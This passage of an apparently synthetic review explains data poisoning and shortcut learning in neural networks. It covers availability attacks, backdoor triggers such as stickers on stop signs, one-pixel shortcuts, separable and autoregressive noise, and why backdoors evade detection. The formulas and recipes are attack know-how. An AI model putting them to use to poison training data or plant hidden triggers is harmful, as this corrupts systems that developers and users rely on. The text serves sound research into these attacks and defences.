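# Data Poisoning and Shortcut Learning: Why Small Changes to Training Data Mislead Neural Networks, and How Sensitivity Differs by Architecture

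## Background: shortcuts, poisoned data and the architectures compared

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. Developers make one by training a neural network on labeled pictures. If nearly every cow in those pictures stands on grass, the network can label cows correctly by detecting grass. A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the data the model is later used on. *Data poisoning* means deliberately altering training data to change how the trained model behaves, for example by planting a shortcut.

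Researchers originally studied shortcuts to explain why models fail on unfamiliar data, and studied poisoning separately, as a computer security problem. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) connected the two subjects in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, arguing that a family of poisoning attacks works by creating shortcuts.

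### Shortcuts nobody planted

The cow example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which shows three photographs of cows with the labels that a commercial recognition service returned. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For cows on a beach, its top five labels described water and shore and mentioned no animal. For the third picture, also taken by the sea, the closest label was "mammal". The three pictures illustrate the problem but are too few to measure it. The paper also did not remove the grass and test again, although Yu and colleagues describe the work that way.

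Beery and colleagues tested how well a classifier recognizes animals at new locations, using pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes. They trained it on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest. It got 19.06% of other pictures from those locations wrong, and 41.04% of pictures from new locations in the same region with the same kinds of animals. Cropping each picture to the animal cut the errors to 8.14% and 19.56%. So scenery mattered, but the error rate still more than doubled at new locations with most of the scenery gone. Differences in lighting or in the cameras themselves may account for some of the remaining gap.

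*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects many such cases. One network detected pneumonia well in X-rays from several hospitals but poorly in X-rays from new ones, because it had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan. Some hospitals had more pneumonia than others, so recognising the hospital helped the network predict the disease. The language model BERT picked the right line of argument more often than chance by detecting the word "not". Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data from elsewhere. The usual test, which randomly splits one dataset into training and held-out data, cannot expose a shortcut because the shortcut is present in both halves.

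Some natural shortcuts are invisible to people. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) examined ImageNet, a collection of labelled web photographs whose standard version has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. They found that JPEG compression settings vary slightly with what a picture shows. Cramér's V, which measures association on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.047 in the standard version and 0.067 in a larger one with some 21,000 classes. Networks trained on the larger version encoded more information about compression, and compression disrupted their object recognition more.

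That comparison alone is weak evidence, since the two groups of networks also differed in training data and slightly in training recipe. So Stojnić and colleagues assigned each class one of 22 compression settings, recompressed every training image, and varied the probability that an image received its class's setting instead of a random one. When class and setting were strongly linked, a network trained on these images recognised ordinary images less well, and it recognised test images better if they had been recompressed by class in the same way. An attacker could use the same procedure to poison training data.

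Shortcuts survived in the large models of early 2025, despite their web-scale training data. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models that answer questions about images, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On 124 real photographs, each with a misleading feature such as an umbrella in sunshine, the best model answered 37.9% correctly, where random guessing would score 40.7%. The same models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. The below-chance score partly reflects how the questions were selected. Yang and colleagues started from questions that GPT-4o had got wrong and kept those where the misleading feature demonstrably hurt at least one of three models. The study therefore doesn't estimate how often shortcuts cause errors in everyday use.

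### How training lets a shortcut in

A neural network contains many adjustable numbers called *weights*. During training, an algorithm runs the network on a batch of labelled examples and computes the *loss*, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct labels. The algorithm then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the whole process many thousands of times.

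The loss depends only on the network's outputs and the labels, so any input feature that brings the outputs closer to the labels lowers it. If a cow's outline and the green background both separate the training examples, the data don't determine which one the network should use.

Geirhos and colleagues show this with a toy problem. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned position and ignored shape, so its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes. Whether a network learns position or shape in a case like this depends on *inductive bias*, the tendency of an architecture and its training method to prefer some solutions that fit the data over others.

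A natural shortcut usually holds for most examples of a class, but a planted one can hold for all of them. The definition in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a taxonomy of the field, explicitly allows for this. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives an extreme example. It used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as frogs and ships. For each class, the researchers chose one pixel position and one colour, and set that pixel to that colour in every training image of the class.

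A standard network trained on the untouched images classified 94.01% of the test images correctly. When trained on the altered images, it classified only 15.56% correctly, while random guessing would give 10%. Yet it classified 99.97% of the altered images correctly, so a developer who looked only at performance on the poisoned data would have thought the model was excellent. To explain why the network relies on the pixel when it could also learn to recognize the frog, we need to look at which features are easiest to learn.

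### What poisoners want

Poisoning the training data of a street sign classifier can serve different goals. *Availability poisoning* aims to ruin accuracy on all clean test data, so that the classifier misreads ordinary signs of every kind too often to be usable. A *backdoor* is a planted link between a trigger and a chosen output. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a classifier that identified a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign carried a special sticker. *Targeted misclassification* concerns one input picked in advance. For example, the classifier reads one particular stop sign, with no sticker on it, as a speed limit but reads the others correctly.

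The names vary between authors. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, calls availability poisoning "indiscriminate", whereas *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) reserves that word for attacks that may add new examples or change existing ones without restriction. People who do not want others to train on their photographs can also use availability poisoning defensively, by altering the photographs before posting them. Researchers call the altered photographs *unlearnable examples*.

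Some kinds of data poisoning are easier for a defender to detect than others. Availability poisoning lowers accuracy on clean data, and NIST considers it usually detectable from standard performance metrics. Backdoors and poisoning aimed at a single input don't lower ordinary accuracy.

The three kinds of attack also differ in how well the idea of a shortcut explains them. Availability attacks and backdoors fit well because both plant a pattern that the network can learn as a shortcut. An availability attack's pattern is absent when the model is in use, while a backdoor's is absent until the attacker adds it to an input. Targeted misclassification fits less well because one common version doesn't use a pattern that predicts the label across the dataset. In that version, which Cinà and colleagues describe, the attacker alters a few training examples so that the network represents them internally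 in almost the same way as the input the attacker wants misclassified.

Backdoors are hard to detect because a training algorithm learns to use a sticker on stop signs in the same way as grass behind cows. NIST reports a result that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features unless the defender assumes something about the attack, for example that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Every detection method therefore relies on some such assumption, which is worth identifying.

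### Two meanings of "small"

The claim that a small manipulation can mislead a network can mean two different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

The change to each example can be small. The *perturbation budget* is the largest change allowed to one example. For images it is usually 8/255, which means the attacker can shift each colour value of a pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255, by at most 8, or about 3% of the range. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, kept nearly all the attacks they compared within this limit, citing earlier findings that people cannot see such changes. But the attacker in these experiments typically alters every training image, which means all 50,000 for CIFAR-10.

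The manipulation may instead alter only a few examples. *Poison count* is the number of altered examples, and *poison fraction* is their share of the training set. *Beyond Full Poisoning* reports that backdoor attacks typically alter under 10% of the data. *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (2024) also reports that targeted and backdoor attacks generally need a smaller share than availability attacks, which often need a large one. When few examples are altered, each can look quite wrong. In the basic backdoor attack, each has a visible patch and a false label. A fraction under 10% can still be a high count in a large dataset, since a tenth of ImageNet is about 128,000 pictures.

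The budget depends on what one measures. Wu and colleagues change only one of the 1,024 pixels in an image, which a person would hardly notice, yet that pixel's colour may change by the full range, far more than 8/255. A statement about small changes is complete only if it gives the size of the change to each example, how that size is measured, and the number of examples changed.

### Terms for describing an attack

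In *clean-label poisoning*, every altered example keeps its correct label, so an audit of the labels will find nothing wrong. This is the realistic case when outsiders supply data but don't label it, as when an attacker submits files to a malware database and antivirus software assigns the labels. According to NIST, clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than attacks that can also change labels.

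A *class-wise perturbation* is one change shared by all examples of a class, while a *sample-wise perturbation* is a separate change for each example. If *x* is an image, *y* its label and *i* its number in the dataset, the altered image is *x* + δ<sub>*y*</sub> in the class-wise case and *x* + δ<sub>*i*</sub> in the sample-wise case, where δ is the perturbation. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and 50,000 training images, so there are ten class-wise patterns or 50,000 sample-wise ones. Yu and colleagues point out that someone protecting photographs might use sample-wise perturbations because anyone who worked out a shared pattern from one leaked image could subtract it from the other images that share it.

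An attacker normally needs a network to compute an effective perturbation but seldom knows which one the victim will train, so the attacker uses a stand-in called a *surrogate model*. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, for example, computed most of their optimised perturbations on one small network, ResNet-18. Surrogates make architectures harder to compare, since a network may resist a perturbation only because the attacker computed it on a different architecture. Some attacks avoid this problem by not using a surrogate, such as that of Wu and colleagues, who choose their pixel from the images alone.

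*Attack success rate* is the share of triggered test inputs that receive the attacker's chosen output. If 1,000 stop signs carry the sticker and the classifier labels 900 of them as speed limit signs, the rate is 90%. This measure applies to backdoors and means little without the accuracy on untriggered inputs. Availability poisoning is measured by accuracy on clean test data, where lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

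### How the architectures combine information

An architecture is the fixed plan by which a network combines the parts of its input, and it can in principle prevent the network from using some shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues say that a convolutional network could not have used position to solve the star-and-moon problem, as their fully connected network did. This protection may be limited, though, because the planted pixel misled both convolutional networks and small vision transformers.

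A *convolutional network* applies the same small filters at every position of an image, so each unit in its first layer responds only to a few neighbouring pixels. Later layers combine these local responses over increasingly large areas. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks with 18 and 50 layers.

A *vision transformer* cuts the image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a list of numbers. In every layer, an operation called attention computes how much each patch should draw on each of the others based on their content, so distant parts of the image can interact even in the first layer.

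*ResMLP*, a network built entirely from multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, plain stacks of fully connected layers), also cuts the image into patches, but it mixes them using the same weights for every image. Between mixing steps, it processes each patch separately with a small two-layer network.

A *state space model* reads its input as a sequence, of words or image patches, and updates a fixed-size state at each step. An early element can affect a later output only through that state, whereas attention connects the two directly.

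## Why a network learns the planted pattern instead of the content

Researchers had several methods for computing availability poisons before they could explain why any of them worked. The methods seem to contradict one another, because some choose perturbations that raise a network's loss and others choose ones that lower it. In 2022, Yu and colleagues found that, for both kinds of perturbation, a very simple model can predict the label from the perturbation alone. That makes the planted pattern easier to learn than the photograph. Researchers have proposed several explanations for why training favours the easier feature so strongly.

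### Three objectives for the same damage

Let *f* be a network, ℓ the loss and *x*<sub>i</sub> + δ<sub>i</sub> an altered training image within the perturbation budget.

A *bi-level* method writes down the attacker's goal directly. It looks for perturbations that

maximise the average of ℓ(*f*<sub>δ</sub>(*x*), *y*) over clean data, where *f*<sub>δ</sub> is the network that minimises Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*<sub>i</sub> + δ<sub>i</sub>), *y*<sub>i</sub>).

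The attacker seeks perturbations that make a network the victim trains on the altered images perform as badly as possible on clean ones. Solving this problem exactly is infeasible for deep networks because testing each candidate set of perturbations would require training another network. The DeepConfuse attack alternates between training a surrogate network for a few steps and updating a second network that generates the perturbations. The neural tangent generalisation attack (NTGA) replaces the surrogate with a mathematical approximation of very wide networks.

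An *error-minimising* method looks for perturbations that

minimise Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*<sub>i</sub> + δ<sub>i</sub>), *y*<sub>i</sub>) over both δ and *f*.

This objective does not include clean data. The idea is that if the perturbations already bring the loss close to zero, training has nothing left to correct, so the network does not need to learn the content. The attacker starts with an untrained surrogate, then alternates between training it briefly and adjusting the perturbations to lower its loss further, until the loss falls below a chosen threshold.

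An *error-maximising* method uses a surrogate *f* that the attacker has already trained and no longer changes. It looks for perturbations that

maximise Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*<sub>i</sub> + δ<sub>i</sub>), *y*<sub>i</sub>).

In the targeted version, the attacker instead minimises the loss for some wrong label *y*′. The results are adversarial examples, inputs altered so that a trained network gets them wrong. The attacker then publishes them as training data with their correct labels.

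In this last method, the attacker might shift every dog picture towards what the surrogate treats as "cat" but keep the label "dog". A new network can then learn that these faint cat features indicate a dog, so it may later classify an ordinary cat as a dog. Such systematic errors would explain why a network trained on these images can score below chance.

### A simple link between perturbation and label

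For each class, a linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds the products to get a score. It then picks the class with the highest score. Data are *linearly separable* if such a classifier can assign every example to its correct class.

Yu and colleagues computed perturbations for CIFAR-10 with four attacks that cover the three families. They gave each perturbation the label of its photograph and fitted a linear classifier to the perturbations alone. They also trained a ResNet-18 on the altered photographs and tested it on clean ones.

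| Training data | Family | Linear classifier's accuracy on the perturbations | ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepConfuse | Bi-level | 100.0% | 28.77% |
| NTGA | Bi-level | 100.0% | 33.29% |
| Error-minimising noise | Error-minimising | 100.0% | 19.93% |
| Adversarial examples | Error-maximising | 91.5% untargeted, 100.0% targeted | 6.25% |
| Unaltered photographs | None | 49.9% (on the photographs) | 94.69% |

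The linear accuracies were measured on the same data that the classifier was fitted to, so they show how simple the link to the label is, not how well it works on new data. Even with 3,072 inputs, a linear classifier can't fit just any data. The same kind of classifier reached only 49.9% on the photographs themselves, and a two-layer network reached 70.1%.

Yu and colleagues also checked whether the surrogates had caused the result. Deep networks usually contain units called ReLUs, which make the network piecewise linear, and perturbations computed on such a network might be simple for that reason. When they replaced the ReLUs with smoothly curved units, the result was almost unchanged, with linear accuracies between 92.7% and 100%.

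Separability does not predict how much damage an attack does. Three of the attacks in the table reach 100% linear accuracy without qualification, but the ResNet-18's accuracy under them ranges from 19.93% to 33.29%. The untargeted adversarial examples have the lowest linear accuracy, and the error-maximising family does the most damage.

The attacks compute a separate perturbation for each image, but Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023) found in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* that perturbations within a class resemble one another. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two patterns that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. For sample-wise error-minimising noise, the average was 0.123 within a class and 0.002 between classes. For NTGA, it was 0.776 and 0.232. Sample-wise noise can thus contain a weak pattern shared within each class, which a linear classifier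 can use to fit the separate perturbations with one set of weights.

Autoregressive noise, in which each value depends on neighbouring values, is an exception that shows an attack can succeed without linear separability. Its perturbations had a within-class similarity of only 0.001, and later work found that they are not linearly separable, yet they cut a ResNet-18's accuracy to 17.18% in Zhu and colleagues' tests.

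### Separable noise made without a model

Successful attacks produce separable perturbations, but this does not show that separability makes the attacks work. To test whether it does, Yu and colleagues created separable noise directly, without training a surrogate model or using the photographs.

They assigned each class a random corner of a high-dimensional cube and drew random points around it, one for each image in the class. If the corners are far enough apart, a flat boundary separates any two classes. They then turned each coordinate of a point into a square of 8 by 8 pixels, assembled the squares into an image-sized pattern, scaled it down, and added it to a photograph. They capped the overall length of the perturbation at the equivalent of a root-mean-square change of 6/255 per value. Generating the noise took less than three seconds, compared with roughly an hour for error-minimising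 or error-maximising perturbations.

A ResNet-18 trained on these images classified 13.54% of clean test images correctly, compared with 94.69% after clean training. Of the six existing attacks in that comparison, only the adversarial examples did more damage. In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) repeated the test with a somewhat smaller perturbation budget. Their ResNet-18 reached 23.92% accuracy after ordinary training on the noisy images, compared with 91.45% after training on clean data. The effect is weaker than Yu and colleagues' figure suggests, but still very large.

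This experiment is better evidence than the linear fits because the researchers introduced the separable pattern themselves and accuracy collapsed. But they go too far in concluding that separability is sufficient for an attack to succeed. When they skipped the step that turns coordinates into squares, the noise was just as separable but test accuracy stayed high. They trained with random cropping and flipping, which shift or mirror an image before each use. After a one-pixel shift, a pattern of 8-pixel squares still mostly lines up with its original position, but a pattern that varies from pixel to pixel does not. Yu and colleagues also suggest that neighbouring pixels need to be similar, as in natural images.

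Zhu and colleagues later produced a second counterexample, class-wise random noise that made the whole dataset linearly separable. It reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 11.02% but left a DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, at 80.63%. A planted pattern works only if it is simple in a form that the particular network and training procedure can exploit.

### How a faint pattern adds up

A change of 8/255 is nearly invisible in any one pixel, but a classifier can combine thousands of such changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it consists of *d* = 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose an attacker gives each class a random pattern in which every value is either +8/255 or −8/255, and adds the frog pattern to every frog image.

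Now take a linear classifier whose weights for "frog" are the frog pattern itself. The classifier multiplies each image value by the corresponding pattern value and adds the results, an operation called the inner product. The pattern's inner product with itself is

3,072 × (8/255)² ≈ 3.0.

Each value contributes less than 0.001, but all 3,072 contributions are positive because each pattern value is multiplied by a copy of itself. The photograph's values are multiplied by the same pattern, whose signs are random, so about half the products are positive and half negative, and they mostly cancel. If the photograph's values are all around 0.5, these products typically add up to about 0.87 or −0.87.

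The other nine classes get a similar contribution from the photograph but almost nothing from the frog pattern, because the inner product of two random patterns of this kind has a magnitude of about 0.05. The frog pattern therefore puts the frog score about 3.0 ahead, and the photograph usually changes the scores too little to erase that lead.

The signal from the planted pattern grows in proportion to the number of pixel values in the image, while the interference from the photograph grows only with the square root of that number. An equally faint pattern is therefore easier to detect in a larger image.

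Zhu and colleagues turned this reasoning into a theorem. For *N* images in *C* classes, with patterns of random values ±ε, the altered dataset is linearly separable with probability at least

1 − *NC* (2e<sup>−*d*ε²/18</sup> + e<sup>−*d*/32</sup>).

Their proof uses the same classifier as above and requires the photograph's inner product with every pattern to stay below a third of *d*ε², and the inner product of any two patterns to stay below a quarter of *d*ε². The correct score then exceeds two thirds of *d*ε², and each wrong score is below seven twelfths of *d*ε². The formula bounds the chance that some image or pattern violates these limits.

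For CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the bound gives no information. *NC* is 500,000 (50,000 images × 10 classes). The exponent *d*ε²/18 is only 0.168, so the first term in the brackets is about 1.69, and the second is negligible. The theorem then guarantees a probability of at least 1 − 845,000, which is negative and therefore holds for any event. For the bound to exceed zero with the same number of images and classes, the attacker would need colour images of roughly 290 by 290 pixels, or a budget of about 73/255.

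Zhu and colleagues applied the classifier to CIFAR-10 with patterns of ±8/255, and it labelled 49,963 of the 50,000 altered images correctly. This result differs greatly from the theorem's because the proof's conditions are much stricter than correct classification requires. With a typical inner product of 0.87 and a limit of about 1.0, roughly a quarter of the pairings between a photograph and a pattern would break the limit. Most of those images are still classified correctly, because the correct label only needs the highest score. The theorem shows how separability depends on image size and budget, and the measurement is the evidence that 8/255 is enough for small images.

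### One pixel, and patterns moved to other images

The one-pixel shortcut concentrates the change instead of spreading it. Wu and colleagues search separately for the best pixel for each class. The candidates are the 1,024 positions in the image combined with eight extreme colours, in which the red, green and blue values are each either 0 or 1. That gives 8,192 candidates per class. For each one, they calculate how far the pixel's colour would have to move in every image of the class, and score the candidate by

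the average change ÷ the variance of the change.

A high score means that the new colour differs strongly, and by a similar amount in every image, from the colours normally found at that position in the class. Pure white would score low at a position where many of the photographs already have bright sky. The search takes about 30 seconds for the dataset.

By the measure used above, this change can be about as large as the faint pattern. If a pixel moves by the full range in all three colour values, the inner product of the change with itself is 3, almost the same as for 3,072 values that each move by 8/255. Most real pixels move less than the full range, so 3 is an upper limit. An extreme colour is also easy for a linear classifier to detect, because the classifier can weight the pixel's three values so that their weighted sum is highest at that colour.

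Wu and colleagues tested whether a network had learned the pixel or the image content by moving the perturbations onto other images. If a photo of a ship carries the perturbation made for a frog, a network that relies on content will classify it as a ship, and one that relies on the perturbation will classify it as a frog. The researchers counted the perturbation's class as correct. A ResNet-18 trained on clean data scored 9.82%, about the same as guessing, while one trained on the one-pixel data scored 72.43%. The corresponding score for error-minimising noise was 48.97%.

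The missing 27.57% does not necessarily mean that the network also used content. As Wu and colleagues define it, the test adds the *difference* between the old and new colour to another image. The pixel in that image starts from a different colour, so it generally ends up near the planted colour, not exactly on it.

Zhu and colleagues ran a harsher version of the test, in which the pattern always came from a different class than the photograph. They tested seven poisons, including NTGA and both class-wise and sample-wise error-minimising noise. The poisoned ResNet-18s predicted the pattern's class at least 99.5% of the time and the photograph's class at most 0.18% of the time. With sample-wise error-minimising noise, they predicted the pattern's class 99.91% of the time, compared with 48.97% in Wu and colleagues' study. The exact percentage seems to depend on the set-up, but in both studies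 the prediction often changed with the pattern. Because the researchers changed only which pattern was paired with which photograph, this is direct evidence that the networks use the pattern.

A simple pattern that works on any image explains many availability attacks, but not robust error-minimising noise, a variant computed on a surrogate that has been hardened against small perturbations. When Liu and colleagues moved its perturbations onto other images, the network predicted the perturbation's class only 17.71% of the time, compared with 88.96% for NTGA. Yet the attack had reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images to 23.24%. Zhu and colleagues found that a linear classifier could fit only 78.49% of the images altered by this method, but nearly all of those altered by ordinary error-minimising noise. The network may be learning a combination of the perturbation and the photograph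 it was made for.

### Why training favours the simpler feature

Wu and colleagues found that a network trained on clean photographs classifies 99.52% of the one-pixel images correctly. So weights that recognise what the images show also fit the poisoned data, but training on that data doesn't find them. There are three main explanations, and they overlap.

*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of trained networks to use a simple predictive feature and ignore a more complex one. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) placed a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class always combined a 0 with a car, and the other a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to predict the label. The trained networks used only the digit. Randomising the digits at test time reduced accuracy to chance, while randomising the photographs made almost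 no difference.

One way to measure a feature's simplicity is to count the straight pieces needed in the boundary between classes. A linearly separable pattern needs only one, so it is as simple as a feature can be. Researchers have proved, for a network with one hidden layer and a specially constructed dataset, that training relies on the linear feature even though another feature also predicts the label.

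If this account is right, a poisoned network should follow the pattern when pattern and content disagree, and the tests with moved patterns confirm this. A more complex pattern should also do less harm, but that is less certain. Ranking the attacks by linear accuracy doesn't rank them by damage, and robust error-minimising noise and autoregressive noise both work even though they are less simple by that measure. Either simplicity is only part of the explanation, or the number of straight pieces is the wrong measure of what is simple for a deep network.

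In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, from its *availability*, how easily a model can extract it. They varied both properties in artificial datasets with two features and measured how much models relied on the more available feature at the expense of the more predictive one. Linear models showed relatively little of this bias, but adding a single hidden layer produced it. A theoretical analysis of very wide networks agreed with the experiments.

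A pattern planted in every image of a class and nowhere else predicts that class perfectly, so a network can rely on it without losing training accuracy. The pattern is also easy to extract, even though a change of 8/255 is faint. As calculated above, the planted signal of a class-wise pattern is about 3.0 along the pattern's direction, while the photograph's contribution is typically below 1.

**Small changes to the weights.** A second explanation is that training begins at random weights and moves in small steps, so if many sets of weights fit the data, it may tend to stop at one close to the start. For linear regression that starts from zero, gradient descent provably finds the solution with the smallest weights. Wu and colleagues extend the idea to deep networks, where it is an approximation, and argue that detecting a pixel requires less change to the weights than recognising an object.

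They tested this by measuring how far the weights of a ResNet-18 had moved (the square root of the summed squared changes) when it first reached 90% accuracy on its training data. The weights moved much less in networks trained on one-pixel data or error-minimising noise than in a network trained on clean images. The explanation predicts this result, but the evidence is only correlational. The poisoned networks also reached high accuracy much sooner, and weights usually move less over fewer training steps. The short distance could therefore be a by-product of fast learning rather than the reason the networks learned the planted pattern.

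Another result from Wu and colleagues is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the argument. They took a ResNet-18 that had already learned clean CIFAR-10 and continued training it on the one-pixel data. Before this further training, it classified 99.52% of those images correctly, so it started very near a good solution. Wu and colleagues report that it still ended up generalising badly, though they give no accuracy for this test.

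A network that already classifies an image correctly may still learn the pixel because the usual loss never reaches exactly zero, and using the pixel lets the network lower its loss by becoming more confident. This would explain why the network learns the pixel, but not why it stops recognising frogs. The training recipe included weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights and might erode the ones the network no longer needs. If this conjecture is right, the training procedure is partly responsible for the damage.

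The third explanation is that the network learns the pattern before the content. Once the pattern has brought the loss near zero, the remaining corrections are too small to teach the network much about the content. A linear classifier shows why the pattern is learned first. If the weights start at zero and the classes are equally large, the first training step moves the weights for "frog" in the direction of the average frog image minus the average of all images. Averaging thousands of different frog images leaves a blur of typical colours, but a pattern shared by all of them keeps its full strength.

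Deep networks learn poisoned data quickly. Zhu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with a very low initial learning rate (the size of each training step) of 0.0001. Training did not converge on clean CIFAR-10, but the network reached 100% training accuracy on the poisoned versions. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues reported that poisons that are learned faster are more effective, which is also the title of their paper.

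Liu and colleagues observed the change of direction during training. They compared the weight changes that would lower the loss on clean batches of images with those that would lower it on poisoned versions of the same batches. Before training, the two were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.634 for the poison they had designed. By the third epoch, or pass through the data, the similarity had fallen to 0.030. From then on, lowering the loss on poisoned images did little to improve performance on clean ones. The similarity was close to zero for all eight poisons they tested by the tenth epoch, although for some it was still above 0.8 after the third.

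In these experiments, patterns that the network learned faster did more damage, but this does not show that speed causes the damage. Simple patterns are also learned faster, so their simplicity could be the cause, and none of the experiments slowed the learning of a pattern while keeping everything else about it the same. Speed alone also doesn't explain how accuracy changes during training. Zhu and colleagues saw accuracy on clean images rise a little and then fall. If learning the pattern only stopped the network from learning more of the content, accuracy should level off rather than fall.

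The evidence that poisoned networks use the pattern is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any one explanation of why. Which defenses might help depends on the explanation. If simplicity matters most, making the pattern harder to extract should work. If speed or distance from the starting weights matters most, changing the training schedule or the starting point might work too, though Wu and colleagues' pretrained network suggests that defenders should not rely on a clean start.

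### Poison built from linear classifiers alone

If a pattern that a linear model can use is what does the damage, an attacker should not need a deep surrogate. Liu and colleagues tested this in 2026 with a method they call Perturbation-Induced Linearization, or PIL. They train a linear classifier on the clean images and then compute a perturbation δ for each image, limited to 8/255 per value, by minimising a weighted sum of two terms:

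The weighted sum is 0.9 × (the classifier's loss when it must predict the label from δ alone) + 0.1 × (the distance of its prediction on *x* − δ from a uniform guess).

Minimising the first term makes δ a clear signal for the class. The second term is meant to hide whatever a linear classifier can learn from the photograph itself. The published image is *x* − δ, and subtracting the signal still marks the class because a new network can learn the reversed pattern just as easily. In effect, the subtraction moves each frog image away from what the linear classifier had learned to classify as a frog, which makes PIL resemble the error-maximising attacks.

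Computing the perturbations for CIFAR-10 took 40.53 seconds, compared with about 15 hours for robust error-minimising noise. A ResNet-18 trained on the perturbed images scored 12.77% on clean images, down from 92.11%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy fell from 66.00% to 2.26%. The four other convolutional networks in the study failed in a similar way. A linear surrogate has no convolutions or hidden layers, so the attack can't depend on the surrogate sharing these features with the networks it misleads.

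The perturbation does its damage almost entirely by adding a predictive pattern rather than by obscuring the photograph's content. A ResNet-18 still reached 90.71% accuracy with only the term that hides the content, compared with 13.12% with only the term that plants the pattern.

Liu and colleagues propose that poisoned data make a deep network behave more like a linear model. They test this indirectly with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every value of a test image by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. FGSM chooses that direction by treating the network as linear near the image, so a large drop in accuracy might indicate that the network is close to linear there.

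One study poisoned half of the training images with PIL and compared the resulting network with one trained only on clean images, equal in number to the unpoisoned half. A change of 1/255 lowered the poisoned network's accuracy from 89.73% to 45.33% and the clean network's from 87.69% to 59.69%, so the poisoned network lost 16.40 percentage points more. Across the eight poisons in the study, this additional loss ranged from 9.60 to 25.44 points for a change of the same size.

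The comparison has another plausible explanation. A network trained on poisoned images has learned to treat faint patterns as evidence for a class, and FGSM can add or remove such patterns, so FGSM should fool the network whether or not it has become more linear. The effect is also less consistent when fewer images are poisoned. With Yu and colleagues' synthetic noise in 20% of the images, the poisoned network lost 28.12 points, less than the clean network's 31.19. PIL does show that a linear model is enough to design a damaging pattern. Testing whether the deep network becomes more linear when it learns that pattern would require a method that does not rely on faint perturbations.

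## What a network still learns from poisoned data

Some researchers go further and claim that poisoned networks learn linear shortcuts and little else. Yu and colleagues suggested that an attack needs separable perturbations to work. Liu and colleagues report that poisoned networks behave more linearly, and suggest that this may reduce their capacity to learn meaningful representations. If these claims are right, every successful poison should help a linear model predict the labels, and a poisoned network should contain little information about what photographs show. Experiments contradict both predictions, though not for every poison.

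### A poison that a linear model cannot fit

The counterexample to the first prediction is autoregressive noise, which Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*. They give each class its own set of eight coefficients for each colour channel. To make a perturbation, they fill the first two rows and columns of a grid with random numbers, then slide a window of 3 by 3 values across the grid. At each stop, the eight values already in the window determine the ninth, in the bottom right corner:

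*x*<sub>9</sub> = β<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + β<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + β<sub>8</sub>*x*<sub>8</sub>.

The researchers cut off the edge of each perturbation, which contains the random start, and scale the rest to a fixed overall length. For CIFAR-10, this is a root-mean-square change of about 4.6/255 per value. Because each image gets a new random start, two frog images get different perturbations that follow the same rule. The method doesn't require a surrogate model or the photographs, and the researchers used the same ten sets of coefficients on three datasets.

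A linear classifier needs a pattern that tends to have the same signs in the same places. Autoregressive noise has no such pattern because its random start is just as likely to have every sign reversed, which reverses the whole perturbation. If a dataset contained every perturbation together with its reverse, a linear classifier could label both correctly for only one of the ten classes and at most one of each pair for the other nine, so its accuracy could not exceed 55%.

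In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) fitted linear classifiers to the perturbations from eleven poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. The classifiers correctly labelled all or nearly all of the perturbations from ten versions, but only 39.58% of the autoregressive perturbations, compared with 53.88% of the clean photographs. When fitted to whole images instead, they correctly labelled 53.97% of the autoregressive-poisoned images and 53.94% of the clean ones, so the autoregressive noise gave a linear model almost no help with the labels. Yet a ResNet-18 trained on the same poisoned images classified only 13.77% of clean test images correctly.

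A small convolutional network can recognise the noise because it can check the rule itself. Take a 3 by 3 filter with the eight coefficients in the first eight places and −1 in the last. On noise from the matching rule, the filter computes

β<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + … + β<sub>8</sub>*x*<sub>8</sub> − *x*<sub>9</sub> = 0

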